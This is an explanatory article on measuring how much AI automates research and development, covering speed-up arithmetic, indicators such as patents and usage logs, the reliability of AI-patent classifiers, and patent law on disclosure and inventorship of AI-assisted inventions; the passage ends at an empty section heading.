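# Measuring How Far AI Automates Research and Development

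## What does it mean to say that AI has automated part of research?

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products, treatments and methods. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have handed parts of that work to AI, such as searching the literature, writing code or drafting papers. Economists, statistical offices, publishers and organisations that evaluate AI now try to estimate how large those parts are. Because nobody can observe the total directly, they use patents, papers, words in published text that suggest AI use, survey answers and company records. The results disagree, partly because the methods have flaws and partly because people use "automated" for several different quantities, including how much a laboratory uses AI, how much faster it works and how much more it discovers. A large increase in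 one of these does not guarantee a large increase in another.

### Why the amount matters

Economists care about the answer mainly because of growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) sorts technologies by how long they raise growth in output per hour. The light bulb made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once the market was saturated, the extra growth stopped, though the gain in output per hour remained. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to further innovations, including more flexible factory layouts. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, so it raised growth through the discoveries that followed. Economists call such a tool an "invention in the method of invention", a term that goes back to Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. Zvi Griliches saw hybrid corn as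 an example in 1957, because hybridisation was a way to create new varieties as well as a source of better corn.

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or other material on request, could turn out to resemble the light bulb or the microscope. To judge which, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, considers whether it improves observation, analysis, organisation and communication in research. It can aid observation by restoring the blurred or missing parts of an image, such as a galaxy seen through an imperfect lens, better than methods that only assume smoothness. It can aid analysis by extracting attitudes and biases from large bodies of text. It aids organisation by supporting "digital twins", computer replicas of physical systems that let a team do research with a smaller institution around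 it. For communication, it can draft literature reviews and grant applications, though the review leaves open whether this saves time once a person has checked and edited the draft.

Baily and colleagues also point to a rise in AI-related patents, heavy use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the kind of work scientists do, and about 60 listed companies per quarter that mention AI near a word like "research" in calls with investors. They conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" for an invention in the method of invention. Their caution seems right, because the four tests concern what the tool can do and none measures how much cheaper research has become. Early versions of the 2025 paper cited a figure for this, from a 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers on materials science, until that author's institution questioned the work.

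Other economists have adopted the same idea. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a way to create software, data, R&D and other intangible assets more efficiently. Even if all these economists are right, the effect may be slow to appear. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of electronic computing by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology came about fifty years later.

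### One laboratory, several quantities

Any measure of automation starts from a list of research tasks, and these lists vary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine stages, including ethics approval and journal publication.

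Six stages will do here. Imagine a laboratory that looks for compounds to slow the growth of a tumour, and suppose that one project takes it 100 working days: 5 to choose a question, 15 to read, 10 to design the experiments, 50 to run them at the bench, 10 to analyse the data and 10 to write the paper. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

*Adoption* is the share of researchers, firms, papers or patents that involve any use of AI. If one doctoral student asks a chatbot to polish the English of an abstract, both the laboratory and the paper count as having adopted AI. The laboratory counts the same as one where AI does all the desk work, so adoption can reach 100% while AI does almost none of the research.

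*Augmentation* means that AI helps a person who still carries out the task, and *automation* means that AI carries out a task that a person would otherwise have done. In the example of the ten days of data analysis, AI augments a postdoc who writes the analysis and accepts suggestions from a model. If the postdoc instead hands over the raw data and reads the finished result, AI has automated the analysis. Plenty of work falls between the two, so Hebenstreit and colleagues use three levels: people do everything, AI does part under close human direction, and AI does expert-level work with little or no supervision. Chan and colleagues apply the word "automation" to the whole range, from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers, so a figure for "automation" in their sense can include a good deal of augmentation.

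*Task share* is the fraction of research work that AI carries out, and it depends a lot on how the tasks are weighted. Hebenstreit and colleagues list nine tasks, of which eight are mainly cognitive and one, running the experiments, is physical. An AI system that did all eight cognitive tasks would have a task share of 89% if each task counted equally. In the imagined laboratory, where bench work takes up half the days, the same system would have a task share of 50% if tasks were weighted by working time. Working time is usually the better weight because it connects to the next quantity.

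*Speed-up* is how many times faster the laboratory finishes a given project with AI than without it. *Output* is the number and quality of the results. Finishing each project in half the time lets the laboratory attempt twice as many if it has enough staff, materials and worthwhile questions, but the speed-up alone does not determine whether more of the compounds work.

### What "half automated" is worth

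The link between task share and speed-up is simple arithmetic. Set the time for a whole project before AI at 1. A fraction *f* of that time goes on tasks that AI will speed up, and the remaining 1 − *f* goes on everything else. If AI makes the first group *k* times faster, those tasks now take *f*/*k*, while the others still take 1 − *f*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up *S*:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

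If AI takes over all the desk work in the laboratory and does it ten times faster, then *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 10. The 50 days at the desk shrink to 5, the 50 days at the bench remain, and the project takes 55 days, so *S* is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As *k* grows without limit, the desk time approaches zero but the bench work still takes 50 days. *S* therefore approaches 2, which means that speeding up the desk work alone can at most double the laboratory's speed.

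| Fraction of time affected (*f*) | Twice as fast (*k* = 2) | Ten times as fast (*k* = 10) | No time at all (*k* → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The table shows the same overall speedup, 1.82, for two different cases, so knowing only that a laboratory works 1.8 times faster doesn't tell you whether AI does half of the work very quickly or modestly speeds up nearly all of it. A more common mistake is the reverse, which is to assume that a large speedup in one task speeds up the whole process as much. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, warns against this with the example of a tool that generates designs 20 times faster but speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, because generation originally took just a fifth of the time.

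*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) credits this limit to Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 showed how the serial part of a computation caps the gain from parallel processing. Applying the limit to research requires two assumptions. The first is that the remaining work stays the same. If the laboratory has to spend 10 extra days checking what the AI produced, the project takes 65 days and the speed-up drops from 1.8 to about 1.5. The second is that the stages happen one after another. If researchers read while their cells grow, faster reading may not shorten the project at all.

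Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed the literature and estimated that current AI gives a speedup of around 2 times, and that future systems could speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. In the imagined laboratory, speeding up only the cognitive tasks 100 times cuts the project from 100 days to 50.5, which makes it almost twice as fast. Speeding up the physical tasks 25 times as well cuts it to 2.5 days, which makes it 40 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on faster experiments, and the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much. One protein-engineering project in the review took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers who ran it thought that continuous operation could reduce this to one or two weeks.

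Amdahl's formula also leaves out a laboratory's ability to reallocate its budget. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the rate of progress per dollar, assuming that machines of every kind, from computers to centrifuges, account for a third of research spending. In this model, if machines became infinitely productive and bottlenecks between tasks were strong, progress would be 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's formula with *f* = 1/3 gives a speedup of 1.5, and spending the former machine budget on people multiplies that by another 1.5.

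In the same model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could be at most 4 times faster. If it took over nine-tenths, the limit would be 225 times. Progress could not become ten times faster until AI took over about half of these tasks, however capable it was. These limits depend on how tightly the tasks constrain one another. Jones assumes strong bottlenecks, in line with the median of earlier estimates across hundreds of fields. He also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects far weaker limits in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work.

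### When people move to new tasks

This section has so far assumed a fixed list of tasks, but in practice, when AI speeds up one kind of work, people do more of it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each taking an hour. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

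There are at least three ways to state the gain:

- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. This is what Amdahl's formula gives for *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 2.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The value of the day's work rises by something in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%.

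The three figures differ more when the time saved is larger. If the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. METR notes that this ordering holds for people who correctly judge where AI helps them and plan their time accordingly, but could reverse for people who do not.

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. In a laboratory, an example might be a full literature review for every passing question. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that for such tasks the time saved can exceed the value gained by any factor. One of the two researchers had started using a coding agent to build personal apps that would once have taken months. They argue that he had built almost none before,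 and that this is evidence of how little the apps were worth to him relative to the time they would have taken.

It also matters when someone measures the time share. Before AI, desk work took 50% of the laboratory's days. With AI, it takes 5 days out of 55, or 9%. An economist who measured the share only after AI was adopted, and put 9% into the formula with *k* = 10, would report a speed-up of 1.09 instead of 1.8.

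The laboratory in this example does not change its mix of tasks. If it did, the error could run the other way, as Cunningham (2026) shows in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* for AI that makes tasks taking up a tenth of someone's time five times faster. If that tenth is measured before AI, output rises by 8.7% when the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions and by 40% when they can replace one another fairly easily. If it is measured after AI, the two figures are swapped. In this analysis, the lower bound is Amdahl's formula with time shares from before AI, and the upper bound is *k*, for someone who can drop all other work and do only what AI speeds up. Where research falls between these bounds is an empirical question; economists have tried to estimate, for example, how well AI can replace human effort in software.

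Records of AI use are especially likely to show time savings larger than the overall gain. In a February analysis of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) points out that the transcripts include extra tasks people would otherwise have skipped, and omit the parts of the day when people work without AI.

New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. Chan and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, where people would increasingly check that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

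### Indicators, and AI as subject or tool

The task share cannot be observed directly, so researchers in this field use *indicators*, which are countable things that stand in for it. An indicator can be accurate as a count and still misleading about the task share. Baily and colleagues report that requests matching the tasks of life, physical and social scientists make up 6.4% of Claude's use, while those occupations make up 0.9% of employment. However, the tasks they class as scientific discovery, such as building a mathematical model of a phenomenon, account for only 0.9% of all requests. Much of the 6.4% is evidently other work, some of which may be ordinary programming, so the comparison with employment can make the use of AI in science look more intense than it is.

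Patents and papers can also cause confusion because they may involve AI as the subject of research or as a tool for it. If the laboratory patents a new neural network for reading microscope images, the patent has *AI as subject*. If it uses an existing model to find a compound and patents the compound, it has used *AI as tool*, and the patent may not mention AI. A count of AI patents includes the first and usually misses the second, although only the second bears on how much of cancer research AI carries out. In their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues separate the two, treating patents as a sign of research on generative AI, and investor calls and chatbot requests as signs of its use in research. Their 2026 review separates them less carefully. It begins its argument that generative AI has improved research performance with the rise in AI patents, though that rise shows only that people are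 inventing more AI.

*Validation* means checking an indicator against independent evidence of how research work changed. For example, a researcher's own estimate of time saved can be checked against measured task times. METR (2026) reports that in its early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Few indicators have been checked this directly. Chan and colleagues conclude that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, and recommend combining several, such as tests of AI ability, staff surveys, time records and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

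| Indicator family | What analysts count | Quantity it observes |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | Patents that describe AI techniques | Inventive work with AI as subject |
| Inventors' and authors' declarations | Patents and papers that acknowledge help from AI | Adoption, reduced by everyone who stays silent |
| Publications on AI methods | Papers that name an AI technique | Adoption, with AI as subject and AI as tool often mixed |
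| Traces in text | Words that language models use more often than people did before 2023 | Adoption at the writing stage |
| Surveys | Answers from researchers and firms | Adoption, and the speed-up people believe they get |
| Usage logs | Requests to chatbots and coding agents | The mix of augmentation and automation where people use AI |
| Company records | Staff time, headcount, spending on computing | Task share, mostly indirectly |
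| Timed experiments | Hours per task with and without AI | Speed-up on the tasks tested |
| Research results | Papers, citations, discoveries | Output, whatever its cause |

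## What do counts of AI patents measure?

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time in exchange for a public description of how it works. Patent offices have published these descriptions in a fairly standard form for decades and in almost every industry, so they are a convenient record of inventive work. AI patents are hard to count, however, because neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI (Fang, Gu et al., 2026, *AI Patents in the United States and China*). Anyone counting them has to decide what AI includes and then search millions of documents for it.

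### How a patent gets the label "AI"

A patent document has an abstract and a set of claims, which state what the patent protects. It also carries codes from a system such as the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which sorts inventions by technology, and it cites earlier patents and scientific papers. Analysts can use any of these to identify AI patents.

The simplest way to count AI patents is to search their text for keywords. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, tried a published list of more than 40 terms on US patents and found that just four of them (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) would catch most of the same patents. Keyword searches depend on applicants' vocabulary, which changes. In 2026 WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, assigned about 14,100 of the previous year's inventions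 to large language models and 557 to "autoregressive models", which produce output one piece at a time, each based on those before it. Large language models are autoregressive by definition, so applicants seem to have switched to the newer term.

A second method combines keywords with classification codes, so that a word like "network" counts only in a relevant field of technology. WIPO has used this method since 2019. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) describes a recent version, which uses CPC groups and a list of AI words and phrases. The OECD extends the list to cover new trends such as generative AI and consults experts before settling on the final version of the search. It designed the procedure to be easy to update, but each update changes the definition of an AI patent slightly, so analysts have to recount earlier years before comparing them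 with later ones.

Analysts can also count a patent as AI if it cites AI research. This method picks up inventions that draw on academic research, but it works unevenly because applicants in some fields cite papers much more than others do. Finally, analysts can train a classifier on examples of AI and non-AI patents and use it to score the rest. The best-known example is the dataset from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

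### The US patent office's dataset

The USPTO first released its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset in 2021, covering 13.2 million patents and published applications. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, extended it to 15.4 million. The dataset divides AI into eight technologies: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which improves solutions through random variation and selection. The original procedure was the same for each:

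1. The team wrote a narrow search and kept only documents that four separate classification systems all placed in the technology. These "seeds" served as examples of AI.
2. They set aside everything closely connected to the seeds through citations, related filings or shared codes, and then everything connected to that. From the remaining documents they drew "anti-seeds" at random, as examples of non-AI.
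3. They trained a neural network on both groups, using abstracts, claims and citations.
4. The network gave every document a score between 0 and 1 for each technology. A document counted as AI if any of its eight scores reached 0.5.

Step 2 makes it likely that the anti-seeds are unrelated to AI, but it also leaves few borderline cases in the network's training data. To test the network, patent examiners labelled 368 documents from outside both groups. The network's *precision*, the share of flagged documents that involved AI, was 40.5%. Its *recall*, the share of AI documents that it flagged, was 37.5%.

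For the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues switched to a language model trained on patents and added 1,147 labelled documents from near the boundary between AI and non-AI. Of the documents that either the old or the new version flagged as AI, 55% were flagged by only one. In a small sample of 30 of these disagreements, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the old one.

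In a second, less encouraging check, three reviewers each took a random 100 of the documents that only the new version had flagged. Overall they judged 39% to be AI, but one reviewer accepted 59% and another 20%. Samples of 100 would not normally differ that much by chance, so the reviewers probably applied different standards. Examiners had similar trouble with the original dataset, reaching a precision of only 35% on a random sample. Pairolero and colleagues suggest this is partly because many applications describe data passing through programmable logic, and it is hard to decide when that amounts to AI. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* also reports substantial limits in widely used methods, including the USPTO's, and describes an attempt to improve on them by cleaning up the labels before training.

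### A classifier with 97% precision

Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds, holding back a fifth of them for testing. They report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. Both figures match the totals from their results for the individual technologies. The classifier flagged 463 test documents, 449 of which were AI, and the test set contained 492 AI documents.

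They present this as a large improvement on the USPTO's 40.5% and 37.5%, but the two tests are not comparable. Their test used seeds and anti-seeds, which the USPTO had chosen as clear cases, while the examiners' 368 documents came from outside those sets. AI documents also made up a fifth of their test, and precision falls when AI is rarer. The classifier wrongly flagged 14 of 1,973 non-AI documents, or about 0.7%. If a technology accounted for 200 of 10,000 patents, or 2%, the classifier would find about 183 of them and wrongly flag about 70 other patents, so its precision would be 72%. Borderline cases would probably lower it further.

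The citation evidence is more convincing. Fang and colleagues treated patents as a reliable core if both classifiers flagged them, and compared how closely the disputed patents were linked to that core. In all seven technologies they kept, the patents that only their classifier flagged had stronger citation links to the core than those that only the USPTO's flagged. (They dropped evolutionary computation, where the classifier missed all six test examples.) Their vocabulary was also closer to the core's, except in language processing. This is good evidence that their list is better than the USPTO's, but it can't confirm a precision of 97% on ordinary patents.

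### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

If an analyst only wants the total, a classifier's mistakes partly cancel out, because false alarms add to the count and missed patents reduce it. The number of correctly flagged patents equals the flagged total times precision. It also equals the true total times recall. Setting these equal gives:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

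Suppose the classifier of Fang and colleagues flags 100 out of 1,000 patents, or 10%. Its precision is 97.0%, so 97 of them are AI patents. The classifier detects 91.3% of all AI patents, so the true number is 97 / 0.913, or about 106, and the corrected share is 10.6%.

The same calculation for the original USPTO classifier gives 10% × 40.5 / 37.5, or 10.8%. This is nearly the same correction, even though most of the patents on the USPTO's list are not AI patents. A total can therefore be about right even when the list behind it is poor. The errors are a much bigger problem for anyone who uses the list to see which firms or industries patent AI, since the wrongly included patents may cluster in particular fields.

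Pairolero and colleagues use this relationship to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, their updated version flags about 50% more documents each year than the original, and they suggest raising the threshold to about 0.86 for a more accurate total. They estimated that value indirectly, by matching the original's output, because they had used the 368 test documents to train the new version.

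The correction is accurate only if the precision and recall used in it are accurate. If the precision on ordinary patents were 80% instead of 97%, the 10% in the example would become 8.8%. Both rates can be calculated only after someone has decided which patents count as AI.

### Four definitions, four different counts

Hötte and colleagues show how much the choice of method for identifying AI patents matters. They applied four methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019: keywords, citations to AI science, WIPO's combination of keywords and classification codes, and the original USPTO classifier.

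| Method | Patents flagged | Trend in the 2010s | Share with public research support, 2010–17 | Share from the pharmaceutical industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | Faster growth | 33% | 1% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | Slower growth | 52% | 17% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | Faster growth | 28% | 1% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | Slower growth | 22% | 1% |

AI patents made up between 3% and 17% of US patents granted in 2019, depending on the method used to identify them. Together, the four methods flagged about 732,000 patents over the whole period, but only 10,062 of these (1.37%) were flagged by all four.

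That last figure makes the disagreement look slightly worse than it is. The keyword list has only 54,145 patents, so the four methods could have agreed on at most 7.4%, even if every keyword patent had been on the other three lists. But methods that flag similar numbers of patents also disagree. In any given year, any two lists shared at most about 20% of their combined patents. At that rate, the WIPO and science-citation lists would each contain only about a third of the other's patents.

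Correcting for classifier errors does not narrow the range of 3% to 17%. If all four methods had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%, each judged by its own definition, the range would become 3.2% to 18.1%. The results differ because the methods define AI differently. The USPTO's definition is deliberately broad and includes technologies much older than deep learning. Even in the newer classification by Fang and colleagues, which keeps the USPTO's categories, planning is the largest technology and machine learning is fifth.

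Pairolero and colleagues compare their dataset with one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which identifies AI patents by keywords and classification codes and feeds into Stanford's AI Index. The CSET dataset included around 75,000 AI patents and applications worldwide in 2020, while the original USPTO model, at a threshold meant to give an accurate total, identified nearly 150,000 in the United States alone. They conclude that the keyword method undercounts AI patents. That is true by their definition of AI, but someone who thinks of AI as mainly machine learning could equally conclude that the USPTO model counts too many.

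Some findings hold in all four sets of patents. AI patenting was limited in the 1990s and grew strongly after 2000. Companies hold between 85% and 91% of the patents, and IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five holders. Hötte and colleagues found no steady trend towards concentration in fewer firms over the three decades. Later patents in a wide range of fields cite AI patents, which fits the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

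Other findings depend on the method. AI invention accelerated in the 2010s if AI patents are identified by keywords, but slowed down if they are identified by science citations. The two methods also give different estimates of how much AI invention relied on public money. Science citations are the only method that puts Apple among the ten largest AI patenters, and the only one that leaves Samsung out. It seems reasonable to trust patent counts on the long-run direction and the leading firms, but not on what percentage of invention is AI.

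### The counts in 2026

In July 2026 WIPO reported that more than 435,000 AI patent families were published in 2025. A *patent family* is the set of filings, in one or more countries, that cover the same invention, so an invention filed in several countries is counted once. Generative AI accounted for 37,808 of the 2025 families (8.7%), twice as many as in 2024. In the same month the data company IFI CLAIMS reported in *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) that 107,279 AI patents were granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than in 2022. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) gives the company's count of AI patent applications in 2025 as 209,518.

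WIPO's count of families is more than twice IFI's count of applications, even though each family contains at least one application and often several. The two organisations must therefore differ in what they call AI, in which documents they cover, or both.

Patent counts also lag behind the research they reflect. An application typically becomes public 18 months after filing, so most families published in 2025 date from roughly mid-2023 to mid-2024. The doubling in generative AI patents therefore reflects an increase in research that began soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Grants take longer still, and their number depends on how quickly patent offices work. IFI reports that US grants of AI patents have fallen by about 7% since 2023, but AI research could easily have grown over the same period.

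Patent counts also reflect national filing habits. Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,000 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, but Chinese applicants file mostly at home. Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 included a filing in a second jurisdiction, which costs money and usually means the owner expects the invention to sell. Some of the rest are too recent to have been filed abroad.

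Comparing countries by AI's share of all patents can give a different result from comparing their AI patent totals. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023, almost four times the 48,197 granted in the United States. But China also granted about four times as many patents overall, so AI's share was nearly the same in both countries, at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States.

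A single company can also substantially change a country's total. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, mostly because of the investment group SoftBank. SoftBank had 2,985, about 8% of the world total for the year, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. Its count probably reflects the company's patent strategy more than Japanese research.

Some of the best-known AI developers hardly appear in patent counts. IFI found 27 US applications from OpenAI in 2025, 7 from Anthropic and none from xAI or DeepSeek. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

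### AI as the invention

Even a perfect count of AI patents would be a poor measure of how much research AI carries out. Abstracts and claims describe the invention, not how people arrived at it, so the counting methods mostly find patents about AI.

Counts of AI patents measure how many patents contain AI, but they are easy to misread as measures of how many inventors used AI to invent. The USPTO's report *Inventing AI* (Toole, Pairolero and colleagues, 2020) said that 25% of inventors granted patents in 2018 "used AI technologies in their granted patents", up from 1% in 1976. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020) repeated the figure. It means that a quarter of these inventors had a patent whose contents the USPTO classified as AI, whether or not AI helped them invent. An engineer who designed a face-recognition camera without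 using AI would be included in the 25%.

These counts would usually not include a compound that the cancer laboratory finds with AI. WIPO does count generative AI for molecules, genes and proteins, but that category had just 766 patent families in 2025, about 2% of the generative AI total. The category also does not measure how many researchers use such tools or how much work the tools do for them.

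Science citations may come closest to identifying the use of AI as a tool, since a drug patent might cite the AI method used to find the drug. That could help explain why 17% of the patents in that set come from the pharmaceutical industry. But an applicant can also cite a paper as background without having used its method.

A count of AI patents does not measure how much of the work of invention AI does, because the count can rise while people still invent without AI, and it need not rise when AI takes over much of the work. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs information about how the inventors worked, either from the applicants or from separate data on which firms use AI.

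## Do patent applicants say when AI helped them invent?

Most patent applicants seem not to say whether they used AI, and the law rarely requires them to. If they did say, reading their applications would be the simplest way to find out, since applicants generally know whether they used it.

A patent has to explain how to make and use the invention, but generally not how anyone thought of it. A drug patent, for example, usually gives a compound's structure, a way to synthesise it and some test results. According to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025), a post on a patent law blog, the main legal test is whether a skilled person could carry out the invention, so applicants can generally leave out how they arrived at it. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) report in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* that the same is true in most countries. In the United States, the way someone made an invention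 cannot count against its patentability. Rai explains in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* that Congress added this rule in 1952, after the Supreme Court had disparaged inventions that seemed to come from routine work.

The drug rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring disease of the lungs, is an example. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, announced that AI had identified the drug's target and that generative AI had designed its structure. In a scientific paper, the company's researchers described how one AI platform ranked the target protein first among its candidates and how another ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose compounds. The researchers chose where on the protein the compound should bind, then selected from the proposed compounds. Yet *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the two US patents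 on the drug name only people as inventors. Rai found none of this account in the patent on the molecule, so anyone who read only that patent would have no reason to count rentosertib as a product of AI.

### Who can be an inventor

US law requires patent applicants to name the inventors. In July 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. He argued that naming himself would be a false statement because he had conceived neither invention. The USPTO refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, agreed that only a human can be an inventor, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports refusals in Europe, Australia,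 Canada and several other places. Germany's patent court accepted a compromise that names Thaler as the inventor and adds that he prompted DABUS.

The best-known applicant to give AI full credit lost almost everywhere. His case was unusual because he denied contributing anything. The Federal Circuit expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they made with AI's help.

The USPTO has since answered that question in two ways. In February 2024 it told examiners that a person must have contributed significantly to every claim. To judge this, it borrowed the *Pannu* factors, a test courts use when several people have worked on an invention. Under this test, each person must have made a contribution that is significant relative to the whole invention and done more than explain what was already known. Someone who only gave an AI system a problem might not qualify as an inventor, but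 someone who wrote a prompt to draw out a particular solution could, as could someone who improved the system's output in the laboratory.

In November 2025 the agency withdrew all of this. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. Because AI is not a person, it cannot be a joint inventor, so the *Pannu* factors apply only when several people took part. Inventorship depends on "conception", which means that the inventor had a specific, settled idea of the complete invention and not just a research plan. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

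Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to a referee's "point of emphasis", in which the rules stay the same but officials apply them differently. Both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, but the new one encourages examiners to be more flexible, so applicants have less to fear from the patent office. Courts do not have to follow the USPTO's view and can still find a patent invalid.

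### Does the duty of candour cover AI?

Everyone involved in a US patent application has a duty to tell the USPTO anything material to whether the invention can be patented. Deliberately withholding something can make the patent unenforceable. Applicants usually meet this duty by submitting earlier publications that resemble their invention. National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions*, which the law firm Sheppard Mullin wrote after the USPTO issued its 2024 guidance, argues that the duty might also cover the use of AI. If AI made the contribution that an applicant credits to a person, that person may not be an inventor, and evidence of this is material. In the 2024 guidance, the USPTO gave almost the same example and urged applicants to take special care.

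In the same guidance, however, the USPTO wrote that it was not changing the duty of disclosure, and that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship. Rai adds that the duty arises only when the information would make a case against the patent, and that few people would file an application they believed to be invalid. The 2025 replacement does not mention the duty of disclosure. The general duty still exists, so an applicant who knows that no person conceived the invention would be taking a serious risk by keeping quiet. But a chemist who used AI to rank compounds, and then chose and modified one of them, probably has nothing to report.

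Even if examiners asked about AI, analysts who search patents might not find the answer. Rai notes that it would go into the file of correspondence between the applicant and the patent office, not into the patent itself.

### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to exaggerate

Doubts about inventorship give applicants one reason not to mention AI. Applicants can normally correct a mistaken list of inventors, but in April 2026 the Federal Circuit held in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a patent is invalid if the list is wrong and cannot legally be corrected. If a court decided that AI had conceived a molecule, the owner could not name the AI as an inventor and might have no person to name instead. *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, an August 2026 article from the law firm Sterne Kessler, warns that the USPTO's current approach could produce many patents with this defect. It proposes that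 Congress let owners file without naming inventors.

Another worry is obviousness, because an invention doesn't deserve a patent if it would have been obvious to an ordinary specialist in the field. More things are obvious to specialists who have AI, so an applicant who admits that a widely available tool suggested the compound gives challengers an argument against the patent. But IPKat's post on Insilico suggests that AI use could also help to show that a compound was *not* obvious, especially if the system found an unexpected benefit. Rai points out that challengers cannot rely on data and skills that the applicant had kept private. A company with its own model and data may therefore have less to lose from mentioning AI than one that used a public chatbot.

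Secrecy can also keep an invention out of the patent record altogether. Whatever their reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic file so few applications that patents are a poor source of evidence on AI's role in AI research. OpenAI has described its GPT-5.3-Codex model as instrumental in creating itself. R&D World also reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design and run more than 36,000 protein synthesis experiments in a robotic laboratory. The two companies published the result, but nobody filed a patent on it.

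Applicants might also overstate AI's role. A start-up could mention AI to impress investors who read its patents. Patent attorneys like to cover every possibility, so they might add a stock sentence saying that "any suitable method, including machine learning" could identify further compounds, even if the inventors used no machine learning. Both motives are plausible, but it is hard to find evidence of either in patents. Rai mentions "AI-washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, but as a possible flaw in a list of companies based on their marketing, not their patents. There seems to be no estimate of how often patents contain empty mentions of AI.

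There is somewhat better evidence about why applicants don't mention AI. Several AI drug companies, including Atomwise and Relay Therapeutics, opposed disclosure in comments to the USPTO and cited the 1952 rule. In an interview in Duke Law School's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), Rai says that companies probably fear trouble over human inventorship. That fear can't be the whole explanation, because Insilico leaves AI out of its patent but describes it at length in a journal, where any competitor's lawyer can read about it. And when Rai read 50 drug patents sampled at random from an earlier dataset, most included little about how the drug was discovered, beyond the names of older molecules that chemists had altered. Applicants may often leave out AI simply because drug patents don't usually describe discovery in detail.

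### Four patents out of 135

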